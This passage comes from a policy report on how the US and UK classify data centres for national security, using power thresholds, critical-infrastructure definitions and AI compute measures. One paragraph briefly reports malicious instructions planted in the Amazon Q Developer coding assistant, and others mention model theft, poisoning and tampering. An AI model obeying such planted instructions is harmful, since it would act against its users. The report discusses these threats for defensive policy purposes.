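# Classifying data centres for national security and deciding which AI compute is strategic

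## What data centres do, and what a classification has to decide

A data centre is a building, or part of one, that houses computers together with the power, cooling and network connections they need. Hospital records, bank payments, email and chatbots all run in data centres. According to the International Energy Agency's 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres worldwide used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. That was 17% more than in 2024, and consumption at sites focused on artificial intelligence (AI) rose by 50%.

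Governments have begun to classify data centres, partly for national security. A site's category can determine whether the state helps to protect it, who may use its machines and how soon it is connected to the electricity grid. The criteria include the harm a failure would cause, the power the site draws, its customers and the speed of its computers. A site can easily qualify under one criterion and not under another.

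### Inside the building

Operators mount the computers, or servers, in tall metal racks. According to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*, servers use around 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre, storage about 5% and networking equipment up to 5%. Cooling uses about 7% at an efficient large site and over 30% at some less efficient ones. Batteries and backup generators keep everything running through a power cut.

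AI equipment draws far more power than conventional servers in the same space. The IEA expects that by 2027 a single advanced rack, the size of a large refrigerator, could have the same peak demand as 65 households. The load at an AI site can also swing by more than half of the site's rated capacity within a second, so operators increasingly install batteries to smooth it.

*Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2025), a House of Commons Library briefing for British members of Parliament, sets out the industry's usual names for types of data centre. An enterprise data centre serves only the organisation that owns it. In a colocation data centre, a company supplies the building, power, cooling and security, and customers rent space for their own machines. The briefing calls it co-hosting when the provider also owns the machines and sells storage and processing as a service. Cloud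 computing takes this model much further, giving customers on-demand access to the provider's computers over the internet. The largest cloud providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) use "hyperscale" sites that can draw over 100 megawatts. An AI data centre is a large facility designed around the specialised equipment for training AI models.

These types overlap, as Clark and colleagues point out. A colocation site may be hyperscale in size and hold AI equipment, because "enterprise" and "colocation" describe ownership, "hyperscale" describes size and "AI" describes the machines. Organisations also use more than one type. In a 2024 government survey that the briefing cites, 68% of large UK businesses used a server room or data centre of their own, 48% used a public cloud and 31% rented space for their own servers.

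Purpose also affects location. Financial firms want their servers nearby because they need very fast responses and signals take time to travel. Developers can train AI models despite that delay, so they can build data centres wherever power is plentiful.

### Chips, clusters, training and inference

Ordinary servers run on central processing units (CPUs), which are good at handling varied instructions. AI models need enormous numbers of similar multiplications and additions, so developers run them on chips that do thousands of these calculations at once. These chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), many of them from Nvidia, or custom designs such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. "AI compute" means computing capacity on such chips.

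A cluster is a group of chips with links fast enough for them to work on one task. Training, the computation that creates or improves a model, depends heavily on those links. In a typical large run, each chip processes its own share of the data, then the chips pool their results to adjust the model's internal numbers, and the cycle repeats many times. One slow link or chip holds up the rest. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now owns the AI developer xAI, apparently had this problem at Colossus 1, its AI data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg account that link delays and mismatched chips frustrated the company's attempt to join Colossus 1 to its other sites. Chips split between two buildings can therefore be less useful for training than the same number in one cluster.

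Inference is the computation that runs a finished model to answer requests. A single request needs only a small group of chips, so an operator can spread requests across many separate machines, even of different generations. Tom's Hardware, in *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, describes training as an expensive one-off and inference as a round-the-clock demand that grows with every user. This contrast is slightly overstated because developers keep retraining and adjusting their models, but demand for training is still less constant. The same chips can do both jobs. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) advertised Colossus 1 for training, fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), inference and scientific computing.

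### Megawatts and FLOP/s

The industry usually states the size of a data centre in megawatts (MW), a measure of how fast it can draw electricity. The figure may be the rated IT load, which leaves out cooling, or total facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads. POST's *What are data centres and how sustainable are they?* (2026), a note from the UK Parliament's science office, quotes a British bill's definition of rated IT load: "maximum electrical power available for the operation of relevant IT equipment". To get total power, the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks large AI sites, says in its *Methodology* that it multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the big cloud companies and by 1.4 for most others. A campus with a rated IT load of 300 MW would thus need 360 to 420 MW in all. Actual use is lower than capacity, typically 60–80% of it by Epoch AI's estimate.

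Computing speed comes in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where each operation is one piece of arithmetic. A figure in FLOP/s means little without the precision of the numbers, because chips generally get through short 8-bit numbers faster than longer ones. Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations and takes Nvidia's H100, an AI chip, as its yardstick:

peak FLOP/s = number of H100-equivalents × 1.979 × 10¹⁵

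By the end of November 2026 Epoch AI listed these as the five largest AI data centres. The last column is simple division.

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 790 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,140 |
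| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,210 |

Colossus 2's theoretical peak works out to about 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of operations it uses. Running at its peak for a day, Colossus 2 would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, though no real run keeps every chip at its peak.

Electrical power is easy to measure, but it is only a rough proxy for what a regulator cares about. New Carlisle has a quarter more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing speed, probably because Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips. The numbers are also estimates, and they go out of date quickly. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power figures to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated 6 November, lists Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle. By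 Epoch AI's count, the record for computing speed at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

### Building, machines, workload, customer, owner

A rule that classifies data centres could apply to the building, the machines inside, the workload they run, the customer who uses them, or the owner. At Colossus 1, which xAI built to compete at the frontier, the owner, customer and workload all changed within two years while the building stayed the same. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX's Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026) reports that xAI built it in 2024 and that SpaceX obtained it by acquiring xAI in 2026. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent all of it, more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), to Anthropic, a rival AI developer. Anthropic planned to use the chips to answer requests from subscribers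 to its chatbot, Claude.

The customer could change again soon. According to SpaceX's IPO filing, quoted by Willison (2026), the agreements with Anthropic run to May 2029, but either party may end them on 90 days' notice. A classification based on the customer could therefore need updating at 90 days' notice.

The "owner" of a data centre can be ambiguous, because one company may own the building, another the chips, and a third may run the site. The chips are usually the larger investment. Epoch AI estimates that an AI data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt (1,000 MW) of IT power, with $26 billion going on servers and networks and $12 billion on land, buildings and utilities. Veld and Baker (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States to estimate how often the operator's nationality could bring a site under foreign legal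 authority. They conclude that building data centres locally does not guarantee a country control over its computing if foreign companies run them.

A single colocation building may contain dozens of tenants' machines, and a cloud provider can run a shop's website and a ministry's email on the same server. Conversely, Epoch AI counts several buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and stand close together (under 10 km, as a rule of thumb), whether or not a network joins them.

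Outsiders can find out much more about some of the five than about others. Epoch AI's researchers recognise data centres in satellite images by their cooling units, backup generators and electrical substations, and they estimate a site's chips from its power. They often cannot tell who uses a site, or how much of it, because the parties keep the rental deals secret. The workload is even harder to identify, because the equipment on the roof does not change when an operator switches from training to inference.

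### Four test sites

Four imaginary sites allow a comparison of the criteria on the same cases. All sizes are rated IT loads.

| | Building | Machines | Workload | Customer | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A | 3 MW colocation building | Ordinary servers, no AI chips | Hospital and bank systems | Hospitals and banks | A landlord company; the tenants own the machines |
| Site B | 300 MW campus | A very large AI cluster | Training AI models | One AI developer | The developer |
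| Site C | 80 MW cloud site | AI chips | Inference on finished models | Consumers and a defence ministry | A cloud company |
| Site D | 8 MW in-house cluster | AI chips | Training biology models | The drug company's own researchers | The drug company |

Site B is about the size of Colossus 1. Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026) put the capacity of all UK data centres at roughly 2,000 MW in the November 2026 edition of the Commons Library briefing, so Site B would equal about 15% of the total. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, Site B would hold about 355,000 H100-equivalents, Site C about 95,000 and Site D about 9,500.

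### Five decisions that hang on a category

The first use of a category is to decide which data centres the state protects. In September 2024 the UK government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, the class of systems whose loss would seriously harm the country. The relevant measure is how much damage spreads beyond a site when it stops. Site A, the smallest of the four, has a strong claim to protection because patients and account holders depend on it. If Site D stopped, most of the loss would probably fall on the drug company.

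Deciding which sites to inspect is different from deciding which are vital. The British Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which had its first reading in November 2025, proposed to treat data centres as essential services and require operators to manage risks such as cyberattacks, according to POST. An inspector checks how well the operator runs the site, and a vital site may be run very well. An official worried about dangerous AI models would want to visit Site B or Site D to learn what the developer is training, but would have no reason to visit Site A.

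Governments also decide who may buy AI chips, chiefly through export controls, and who may rent time on them. The concern is what a particular customer could do with the computing power, so Site A is irrelevant here. Renting complicates these decisions because customers can use chips without possessing them. Veld and Baker see this as an opportunity for Washington, since data centre operators could enforce rules on chips that have already left the country, where export controls have little reach.

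Grid connections are scarce, and in Britain a developer can wait years for one. Clark and colleagues report that under the voluntary Data Centre Covenant of October 2026, "strategic" data centres that meet the government's tests get help connecting sooner. "Exceptionally strategic" ones may use on-site generation, such as gas turbines, while they wait. The size of the request matters here because Site A's 3 MW would make little difference to a grid planner, whereas Site B needs as much power as a large factory or more.

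The last decision is what armed forces may attack, and an enemy makes it as well as the home government. *When data centres become targets*, an opinion article by Jabbour for the World Economic Forum, recounts how Iranian drones struck Amazon's cloud facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. Iranian state media called the facilities part of "the enemy's technological infrastructure". Whether such a strike is lawful depends on what the site contributes to military action, and Site C differs from the other three in this respect because it has a defence ministry as a customer.

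A single national label would give companies one list to check and spare ministries arguments over rival definitions, but it would be hard to use the same label for both protection and grid priority. Protection can cover a whole sector, as the British designation does, whereas priority for grid connections is useful only if most applicants lack it. A label that covered Site A and the other 450 or so large data centres in the UK could not ration connections, and one narrow enough to do so would probably leave out Site A's hospitals. In practice, the UK has kept the two purposes separate, with a broad status for the sector and a narrower "strategic" tier for the grid.

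Rules with different aims can also conflict at a single site. Jabbour, citing Reuters, notes that after the strikes in the Gulf, an insurance platform in the Emirates worked with Amazon to move its systems temporarily out of the region. It needed a regulator's approval first, because local rules required insurance data to stay in the country.

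## Critical infrastructure: judging a site by the harm if it fails

One way to classify a data centre is to ask what else would stop working if it failed. Governments call the assets that matter most on this test "critical infrastructure". The idea comes from bombing strategy between the world wars, when American and British military theorists looked for the few industrial sites whose loss would cripple an enemy's economy, according to the US Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Allied planners then had persistent trouble finding such sites, because the Axis war economy often absorbed the damage. Since the 1990s, American officials have used the same reasoning to decide what to protect at home.

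### The American definition

Congress wrote the current US definition of critical infrastructure, in section 5195c of title 42 of the US Code, shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual", that are "so vital to the United States" that their "incapacity or destruction" would have a "debilitating impact" on security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

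The phrase "physical or virtual" covers almost any kind of asset. A building can qualify, and so can a cloud platform or, arguably, a trained AI model's weights, the file of numbers that makes the model work. Size and ownership don't affect whether an asset qualifies.

The asset must be vital to the whole country. A hospital's computers matter enormously to its town, but that alone is not enough.

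"Incapacity or destruction" names the event to imagine, and in both cases the thing stops working. The definition does not mention copying or stealing.

The harm must be "debilitating", which is a high bar, though the law gives no figure for it. By comparison, a separate law on grid emergencies covers equipment whose loss would merely "negatively affect" security, the economy or public health. The "debilitating" test does not depend on how likely the harm is, so a remote, heavily guarded dam counts as much as an exposed one with the same towns downstream. A full risk assessment would also consider who wants to attack and how easily they could.

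Finally, the harm may fall on security, the economy, public health or safety, or "any combination" of them. A natural reading is that a site could qualify because of its combined harms, even if none of them would be enough alone.

US officials struggled to judge sites by the harm their failure would cause. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) asked states and territories to nominate assets, and the Congressional Research Service recounts that the DHS database grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, with petting zoos and water parks listed alongside nuclear power plants. San Francisco listed its light rail system as one asset, while New York City listed its subway stations separately. Congress ordered a separate, classified list in 2007, and DHS later set thresholds for deaths, economic loss, how long a mass evacuation would last and effects on national security. By May 2021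 that list held 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top tier. Even so, officials and companies told Congress's auditors in 2022 that the results were of little use.

Site A, the 3 MW colocation building that serves hospitals and banks, shows why this test is hard to apply. If it failed for a day, doctors would work from paper, postpone operations and lose sight of test results, and some customers could not pay for things. That probably wouldn't debilitate the United States, unless one of the banks processes payments for many others. The harm depends on what the tenants do there and whether they keep a working copy of their systems elsewhere. Neither is apparent from the site's size, and the landlord may not know.

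Site A is more critical if a hospital that uses it saves money by not having a backup site. This has an awkward result if the label brings free government help, because tenants that didn't pay for backups get more of it. Resilience policies accept this because they aim to make any single site matter less.

American officials therefore also use 16 broad critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy, communications and information technology. Each has a lead federal agency, and companies mostly take part voluntarily. A company can belong to a sector without owning anything that meets the 2001 definition. Data centres have no sector of their own. Montgomery (2026) places them partly under information technology and partly under communications. Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, was testifying to a House subcommittee for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank.

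### Four conditions for a new sector

The sector list can grow. In 2021 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that coordinates this work, proposed a framework for deciding when it should. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026, applied the framework to AI and called on the president to designate an AI sector. The group is a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy. In its account, a candidate has to meet four conditions:

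1. It groups together assets and networks that perform common functions for the state, the economy or the public.
2. Disrupting it would do debilitating harm to security, the economy, public health or safety.
3. Existing rules and institutions do not adequately manage its risks.
4. It would benefit meaningfully from the coordination that comes with the status.

The group's AI sector has four components: the development of models and their software; the data centres and hardware that run AI workloads; the design, manufacture and supply chain of AI chips; and the platforms that deliver AI services to users. Membership depends on having the "primary purpose" of developing, training, deploying or operating AI systems.

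These sites share a purpose, but it is much less clear that they share a function. When a data centre that answers users' requests fails, the service stops within seconds. When a chip factory closes, chips already installed keep working, and the harm builds up over months as new supply runs short. A laboratory that designs models could shut for a week with few outsiders noticing. An official ranking these sites by harm would need to measure it over a different period for each.

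The group's inclusion of chipmaking also fits poorly with its own definition. Factories that produce the most advanced AI chips make processors for phones and laptops too, so AI is hardly their primary purpose. Many are in East Asia, where a voluntary American partnership has little reach. The definition also covers outside infrastructure built specially for AI computing, so a gas turbine on an AI campus would seem to belong to both the energy and AI sectors.

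There is a reasonable case for the wide definition. Saboteurs could slip slightly impure materials into a chip factory's supplies and leave data centres short of chips, so it is useful for people in both industries to know each other. Existing sectors are broad too. But the proposed sector works better as a list of whom to invite to a meeting, which can be much longer, than as a list of what to guard. It would include Site B, the 300 MW training campus, and leave out Site A, where an outage could interrupt medical care.

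The clearest evidence that a data centre's failure can cause debilitating harm comes from ordinary cloud computing. In October 2025 a fault in the system that matches internet names to addresses disrupted one region of Amazon's cloud. Montgomery told the subcommittee that it affected Delta Air Lines, AT&T, Zoom, the payment service Venmo and global banks, among others. It lasted less than a day and may have cost the world economy billions of dollars. One of Iran's two strikes on Amazon's Gulf sites caused little disruption, but the other left millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi without transport, food delivery or financial services.

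Nobody in those accounts was stranded by a chatbot outage. For AI itself, the group relies mainly on evidence of use. In a 2024 survey by the accountancy firm Ernst & Young, 64% of US federal employees used an AI application several times a week or daily. But frequent use doesn't show that people couldn't do without AI for a day. The group's notes cite a 2025 study in which 60% of organisations had evaluated AI tools built for business but only 5% had put them into production. The 5% figure is probably out of date, and dependence must have grown since, but the study shows how much more common use can be than reliance.

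The military evidence is stronger. The US armed forces have used AI tools for targeting in Iran, and in 2026 the Pentagon made Palantir's Maven Smart System, which supports command decisions, a permanent programme. An outage during an operation could lead to deaths. That risk would justify protecting the machines that serve the military, but it gives little reason to protect other AI data centres.

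The group's best argument here is that a few companies supply the models behind a great many products, so one failure could affect banks, hospitals and power companies on the same day. How bad that would be depends on how quickly customers could switch to a rival model, which the report does not estimate.

In 2024 the Biden administration renewed the list of critical infrastructure sectors and declined to add space systems or the bioeconomy. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that they were left out because agencies already regulated them or because their risks were not distinctive. AI, it says, has no comparable regulator and faces threats that other sectors do not, such as the poisoning of training data and the theft of model weights.

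The comparison with space helps the group less than it suggests. Officials said a standalone space sector did not make sense because space was already so ingrained in "many different sectors". The case for an AI sector rests heavily on AI being interwoven with finance, energy and government, so the same objection should apply to AI unless the threats peculiar to AI outweigh it. The claim of a gap is also weakest for the data centres, which already belong to two sectors, and strongest for the models.

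Designation can give data centres access to federal services, many of them free, including help after an attack, security software and real-time intelligence on threats. But CISA, which would coordinate this support, has lost many of its staff. MeriTalk's *CISA Chief Warns Cyber Threats Put Americans' Way of Life at Risk* reports that the agency lost about a third of its workforce in the first year of Donald Trump's second term. It has since begun hiring again. Montgomery cites press reports that the division dealing with outside partners lost as many as 95% of its staff. A new sector would have to compete with existing ones for CISA's help.

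### Hayden, Kolasky and ANCHOR-CI

Two former officials interviewed for CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* expect the most important AI companies or models to get critical infrastructure status eventually, but have doubts about how they would get it.

Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary at DHS, predicts a turf war over which department would lead. The report's co-author Jessica Maksimov favours CISA because it already works across departments and manages other sectors. CyberScoop notes that Commerce and the Treasury have had more prominent roles in Trump's AI policy. Hayden points out that every agency has to agree on the lead before a designation can go through, and he saw the effort to create a space sector run into this problem. He thinks existing sectors, such as information technology, could instead cover frontier models (the most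 capable ones).

Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, is sceptical of the sector model. He told CyberScoop that the 16 existing sectors are "all over the place" in how they function, so telling AI companies to behave like the others would give them little guidance. He also thinks each existing sector needs to understand its own reliance on AI, and that a separate AI sector would not achieve this.

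A new programme has weakened the case for a new sector. Until 2025 companies and officials discussed weaknesses in private through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which gave those meetings legal protection. DHS ended the council in March 2025, and Montgomery says industry leaders then cancelled meetings and withheld the findings of a cyber working group. In July 2026 DHS launched a replacement, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience (ANCHOR-CI).

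According to Hayden, ANCHOR-CI lets CISA call meetings at short notice when a threat emerges and lets the agency's director add individual companies to existing sectors. If so, CISA could add an AI developer or a data centre operator to the information technology sector without a presidential memorandum. That would meet much of the demand for coordination, but less of the demand for AI-specific security standards, which someone with expertise and a mandate would have to write. Kolasky thinks it is still unclear whether ANCHOR-CI will improve on what it replaced.

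Supporters of designation also disagree about its purpose. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants mandatory incident reporting and, with help from Congress, enforceable security standards. *The government must designate AI as critical infrastructure sooner rather than later*, a commentary in the cybersecurity trade publication SC Media, warns against using designation as a "regulatory hammer" and favours an emphasis on recovering quickly from attacks. Companies that welcome free threat intelligence may be much less keen on mandatory reporting and enforceable standards.

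### The administration's position

By late July 2026, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, had distinguished AI from the infrastructure that supports it, a distinction the administration still seems to follow. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* quotes him describing AI as something "derived from things that critical infrastructure support and provide". He called the things that make AI work, including data centres and communications networks, "probably critical". On this view, a data centre may count as critical infrastructure but an AI model does not. Andersen also said the agency was moving away from labelling whole industries as critical and towards identifying the specific systems whose loss would do the most harm.

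His statements since September fit that approach. On 9 September he said that the government could not protect every system equally and had to concentrate on the gravest consequences. A week later, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* (Geller, 2026) reported his hiring plans. Since CISA wants generalists, it is unlikely to be preparing a seventeenth sector.

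Other officials have talked about AI mainly as a tool that infrastructure companies use or as a weapon that attackers use against them. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, wants critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defence and has urged chief executives to watch how their AI agents behave (Starks, 2026, *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*). Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out* summarises the strategy CISA published in October. It lists commitments such as coordinating the security of new technologies, including "superintelligence", but mentions no AI sector.

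Trump's AI task force met on 12 November and discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. It separately discussed how to encourage critical infrastructure companies to disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. A government statement of 2 December also treated the two groups separately. It listed AI developers, cloud providers and chip companies as parts of the "SI ecosystem" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence) and then named "our critical infrastructure providers", as quoted in The Blaze's *'Critical': Feds urge immediate nationwide update to critical cyber systems* (2026).

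None of these announcements creates an AI sector or rules one out, and a phrase in a press statement is weak evidence of legal policy. Still, the administration appears to be building separate arrangements for AI companies that include much of the reporting and information-sharing a sector designation would bring.

### The British designation of 2024

The British government chose the building as the unit to classify. On 12 September 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced that UK data centres had become critical national infrastructure, the first addition since space and defence in 2015. The announcement described data centres as the buildings that store much of the country's data, such as health records and financial information. It applied to them as a class, regardless of whether they held AI chips or how important any one site was, so it would cover both Site A and Site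 B.

The government immediately set up a team of senior officials to monitor threats to data centres and gave operators priority access to the security agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre. It also promised to coordinate the emergency services in an incident.

Those are changes in how officials behave. The status itself placed no duties on operators and gave no regulator the power to inspect or fine them. Ministers left that to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which proposed legal duties for operators above a megawatt threshold.

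This order of events lets a government offer help to hundreds of sites without first proving that each is vital, because the help costs little and most of it is useful only in an emergency. Legal duties cost operators money, so Parliament needs a sharper boundary for them. But the label gives officials almost no guidance on which site to save first if several fail together. They still need a list like the American one for that, with the same difficulties in compiling it.

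The British definition of critical national infrastructure also differs by covering the "loss or compromise" of an asset, and the harms it lists include damage to the integrity of essential services as well as to their availability. It would clearly cover a hospital database that keeps running but shows the wrong blood groups.

### Harm without an outage

The main objection to the American test can be set out in four premises and a conclusion.

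1. The test measures the harm that follows when a site stops working.
2. A training site can stop for a day and hurt hardly anyone outside the company.
3. Someone who stole a model from that site, or tampered with it during training, could do great harm while the site kept running.
4. A category that guides protection should pick out the sites through which an attacker could do the most harm.

Therefore the test passes over some of the sites that most need protection. The table compares the two test sites.

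| Event | Site A: hospitals and banks, 3 MW | Site B: AI training, 300 MW |
|---|---|---|
| One-day outage | Delayed treatment and failed payments, less if tenants have backups | A training run finishes a day late |
| Destruction | Weeks of disruption for patients and account holders | Loss of roughly $11 billion of buildings and equipment; months of delay for one developer |
| Theft | Exposure of medical and financial records | A rival or hostile state gets a model that cost a fortune to train |
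| Tampering | Wrong records, possibly wrong treatment | A hidden flaw in a model that many other products may use |

The $11 billion figure is based on Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. Losing $11 billion would be huge for a company, but it is a few hundredths of one per cent of annual US output. Judged only by the harm an outage would cause, Site A has the stronger claim to being critical infrastructure, even though Site B draws a hundred times as much power.

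A defender of the test might point to the broader wording that American policy already uses elsewhere. CISA's list of 55 "national critical functions", such as supplying or distributing essential services, covers their "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction". Corruption is a fair description of tampering, so officials could deal with a poisoned model without a new law. Theft is harder to fit in, because a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original unchanged and every function continues.

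The definition also decides only which assets count as critical infrastructure, and those assets can then be protected against dangers other than the one that qualified them. A 2003 presidential directive told agencies to guard critical infrastructure against efforts to "destroy, incapacitate, or exploit" it. Telephone networks qualify because the country cannot do without them, yet the worst recent attack on them, by the Chinese state group known as Salt Typhoon, was espionage and left the phones working. Montgomery says the group got into at least nine American telecoms and internet companies and stole recordings of senior officials' calls. This reply works for Site A, whose patient records would benefit from protection the site earned on other grounds, but not for Site B, which does not meet the definition.

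The second premise is also open to challenge, because large AI sites can hurt others when they suddenly stop using electricity. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that if many data centres in one region disconnect at once during a grid disturbance, the abrupt loss of demand can destabilise the regional power system. This would take several sites the size of Site B, since its 300 MW is less than the output of a large power station, whose loss grid operators routinely plan for. Training sites can also switch to serving users. When Colossus 1 went from xAI's own use to answering requests for Anthropic's subscribers, an outage there began to matter to many more people. A training site's outage is therefore not always harmless, but these points do not make it comparable to the harm from a stolen or sabotaged model.

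Others would accept that theft and tampering are dangerous but doubt that the site is the right thing to label, because many of the attacks do not go through the data centre. In July 2025 an attacker exploited a flaw in the way Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant with 964,000 installations, was built and distributed, and put malicious instructions into it. Only a syntax error stopped the instructions from running, and physical security at a data centre would have made no difference. Rivals can also imitate a model by "distillation", sending it huge numbers of questions and training a new model on the answers.

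This weakens the third premise without defeating it. The building's security still matters, because an intruder or a dishonest technician could get at the weights and training data on its machines. Someone outside may even learn secrets from fluctuations in a site's power use. But protecting the model would also mean securing the developer's offices and every other data centre that holds a copy. The American definition would allow that, at least in principle, because it includes "virtual" assets.

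The disagreement is over the fourth premise. Andersen's argument for concentrating on a few systems counts against it. A label that covered every site with something worth stealing would include banks, law firms, drug companies and much of the defence industry, and DHS has already had trouble with a list of 77,069 entries. Those who prefer a narrow test can argue that its only purpose is to keep essential services running, and that governments should deal with theft separately, through security standards for whoever holds valuable models.

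That division of labour seems right, provided the separate standards exist and apply to the sites in question. Until they do, a government that relies on the outage test alone will give Site A close attention and Site B rather little, even if Site B holds the most dangerous model in the country.

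## Electrical power as the dividing line

An official who judges a data centre by the harm its failure would cause has to investigate its tenants. Lawmakers have often avoided that work by imposing duties only on sites above a certain electrical capacity, measured in megawatts.

Megawatts work well as a dividing line, partly because the industry already describes data centres by their power. A developer has to settle the figure early to buy transformers and apply for a grid connection, so the owner and the regulator can both know it before the site opens, and an engineer can check it later. The figure also leaves much less room for dispute than a word like "debilitating".

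A numerical threshold also lets operators classify themselves. Under the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), a company whose data centre reached the threshold would automatically become a regulated operator and have three months to report itself. This works only if every operator can tell whether its data centre reaches the threshold, and a landlord can tell because it knows how much power its building can supply.

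### The British thresholds

The bill would add data centres to the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, the UK's cybersecurity rules for essential services such as energy, transport and health. Operators would have to manage risks to their computer systems, limit the effects of incidents and report serious ones to Ofcom, the communications regulator. The original text made the technology secretary a joint regulator. Ministers moved to drop that role after operators complained about answering to two regulators, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript of the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*.

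In the bill, a "data centre service" means providing a physical structure that has an area for housing, connecting and operating IT equipment, plus supporting infrastructure for at least one of electricity supply, air and temperature control, security, or resilience. An office cupboard with a few servers and an air conditioner would probably qualify. Because the definition is so broad, who has to comply depends almost entirely on the thresholds.

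A site that serves outside customers reaches the threshold at a rated IT load of 1 MW, while a site run on an "enterprise basis" reaches it at 10 MW. An enterprise site is one that someone owns or manages in connection with their own business or other activity, and its sole purpose is to provide IT services for that business or activity.

Kanishka Narayan, the minister who took the bill through committee, said the thresholds would capture the sites whose disruption could do the most damage, without burdening smaller operators. The tenfold gap fits that aim. When a shared building fails, many organisations lose their systems at once, and they have little say in how the landlord maintains the generators. A company that neglects its own data centre bears much of the loss, so it has a stronger reason to maintain the site properly.

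The main example in the government's March 2026 factsheet, *Data centres*, fits this reasoning less well. During the July 2022 heatwave, two data centres serving a National Health Service (NHS) trust failed, and most clinical IT systems went down at three hospitals. If the trust ran those sites for itself, each would have needed 10 MW to come under the new rules, and few hospitals have computer rooms close to that size. The thresholds could therefore miss the failure that the government cites to justify them. NHS trusts already have security duties under the 2018 regulations as healthcare providers, which narrows this gap.

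A power threshold still leaves some room for argument. The bill counts the maximum power "available" to the IT equipment, whereas the factsheet describes rated IT load as the power supplied to installed equipment in normal operation. A hall with 1.5 MW available but only 0.6 MW of machines would be above the threshold under the bill's wording, which would prevail, and arguably below it under the factsheet's. A developer can also avoid the duties by building just under the threshold, for example a new colocation building with 0.95 MW.

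A "structure" in the bill can be part of a building or a group of buildings. This makes it harder for an operator to avoid the bill by dividing a campus into small halls, but the bill doesn't say how far apart two buildings must be to count as separate sites. Epoch AI's rule of thumb of 10 km works for a database, but an operator facing fines would want a firmer rule.

The threshold also applies to each data centre separately. Suppose a company runs twenty 0.9 MW colocation sites in different cities and manages them all through the same software. One cyberattack on that software could stop 18 MW of computing, yet no site would reach the 1 MW threshold. This is an odd gap in a cybersecurity law, since attackers can move between sites that share a network much more easily than a fire or flood can.

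The same bill does use a combined total for companies that remotely control appliances such as car chargers and heat pumps. These companies would come under the rules once they could switch 300 MW across all the appliances they manage. That threshold measures the danger directly, because switching that much power at once could disrupt the electricity grid, whereas a data centre's power is only a proxy for the importance of the work done there.

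### Secret sites and changing the numbers

The rules would cover most data centres that the government runs or hires. The bill exempts the UK's three intelligence agencies (MI5, MI6 and GCHQ). It also exempts commercial services for the government "to the extent" that they exist to store, process or transmit information classed as secret or top secret.

Site C, the 80 MW cloud site with a defence ministry among its customers, shows what "to the extent" could mean. If the ministry is British and keeps secret files there, Ofcom would oversee the site's consumer services but not the part holding those files, although both depend on the same generators and cooling. If the ministry uses the site only for payroll, the exemption does not apply. Ofcom's list of regulated operators would therefore be a poor guide to the sites that matter most to national security, because the exemption would deliberately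 leave out some of the most sensitive ones.

According to the factsheet, the scope will be adjustable as technology, the market and the risks change. Ministers could do much of this through secondary legislation, which Parliament can normally accept or reject but not amend. Ben Spencer, who led for the Conservatives in committee, complained that the bill left so much to later regulations that MPs could hardly scrutinise it. His complaint applies more to the duties on operators than to the thresholds, because ministers may well need to revise a figure in megawatts every few years and anyone can see the change.

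### Small sites that matter

On 5 February 2026 Alison Griffiths, a Conservative MP, told the committee that capacity "is not the same as criticality". She argued that a large backup site can pose less risk than a smaller one on which many services depend. Narayan largely conceded the point, describing capacity as "a proxy" for how essential a site is. He said that small, critical sites supplying essential services would come "in part" under the bill's separate rules for critical suppliers.

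Under those rules, a regulator could designate a company if four conditions held:

1. The company supplies goods or services directly to an organisation that the regulator oversees.
2. It relies on network and information systems to do so.
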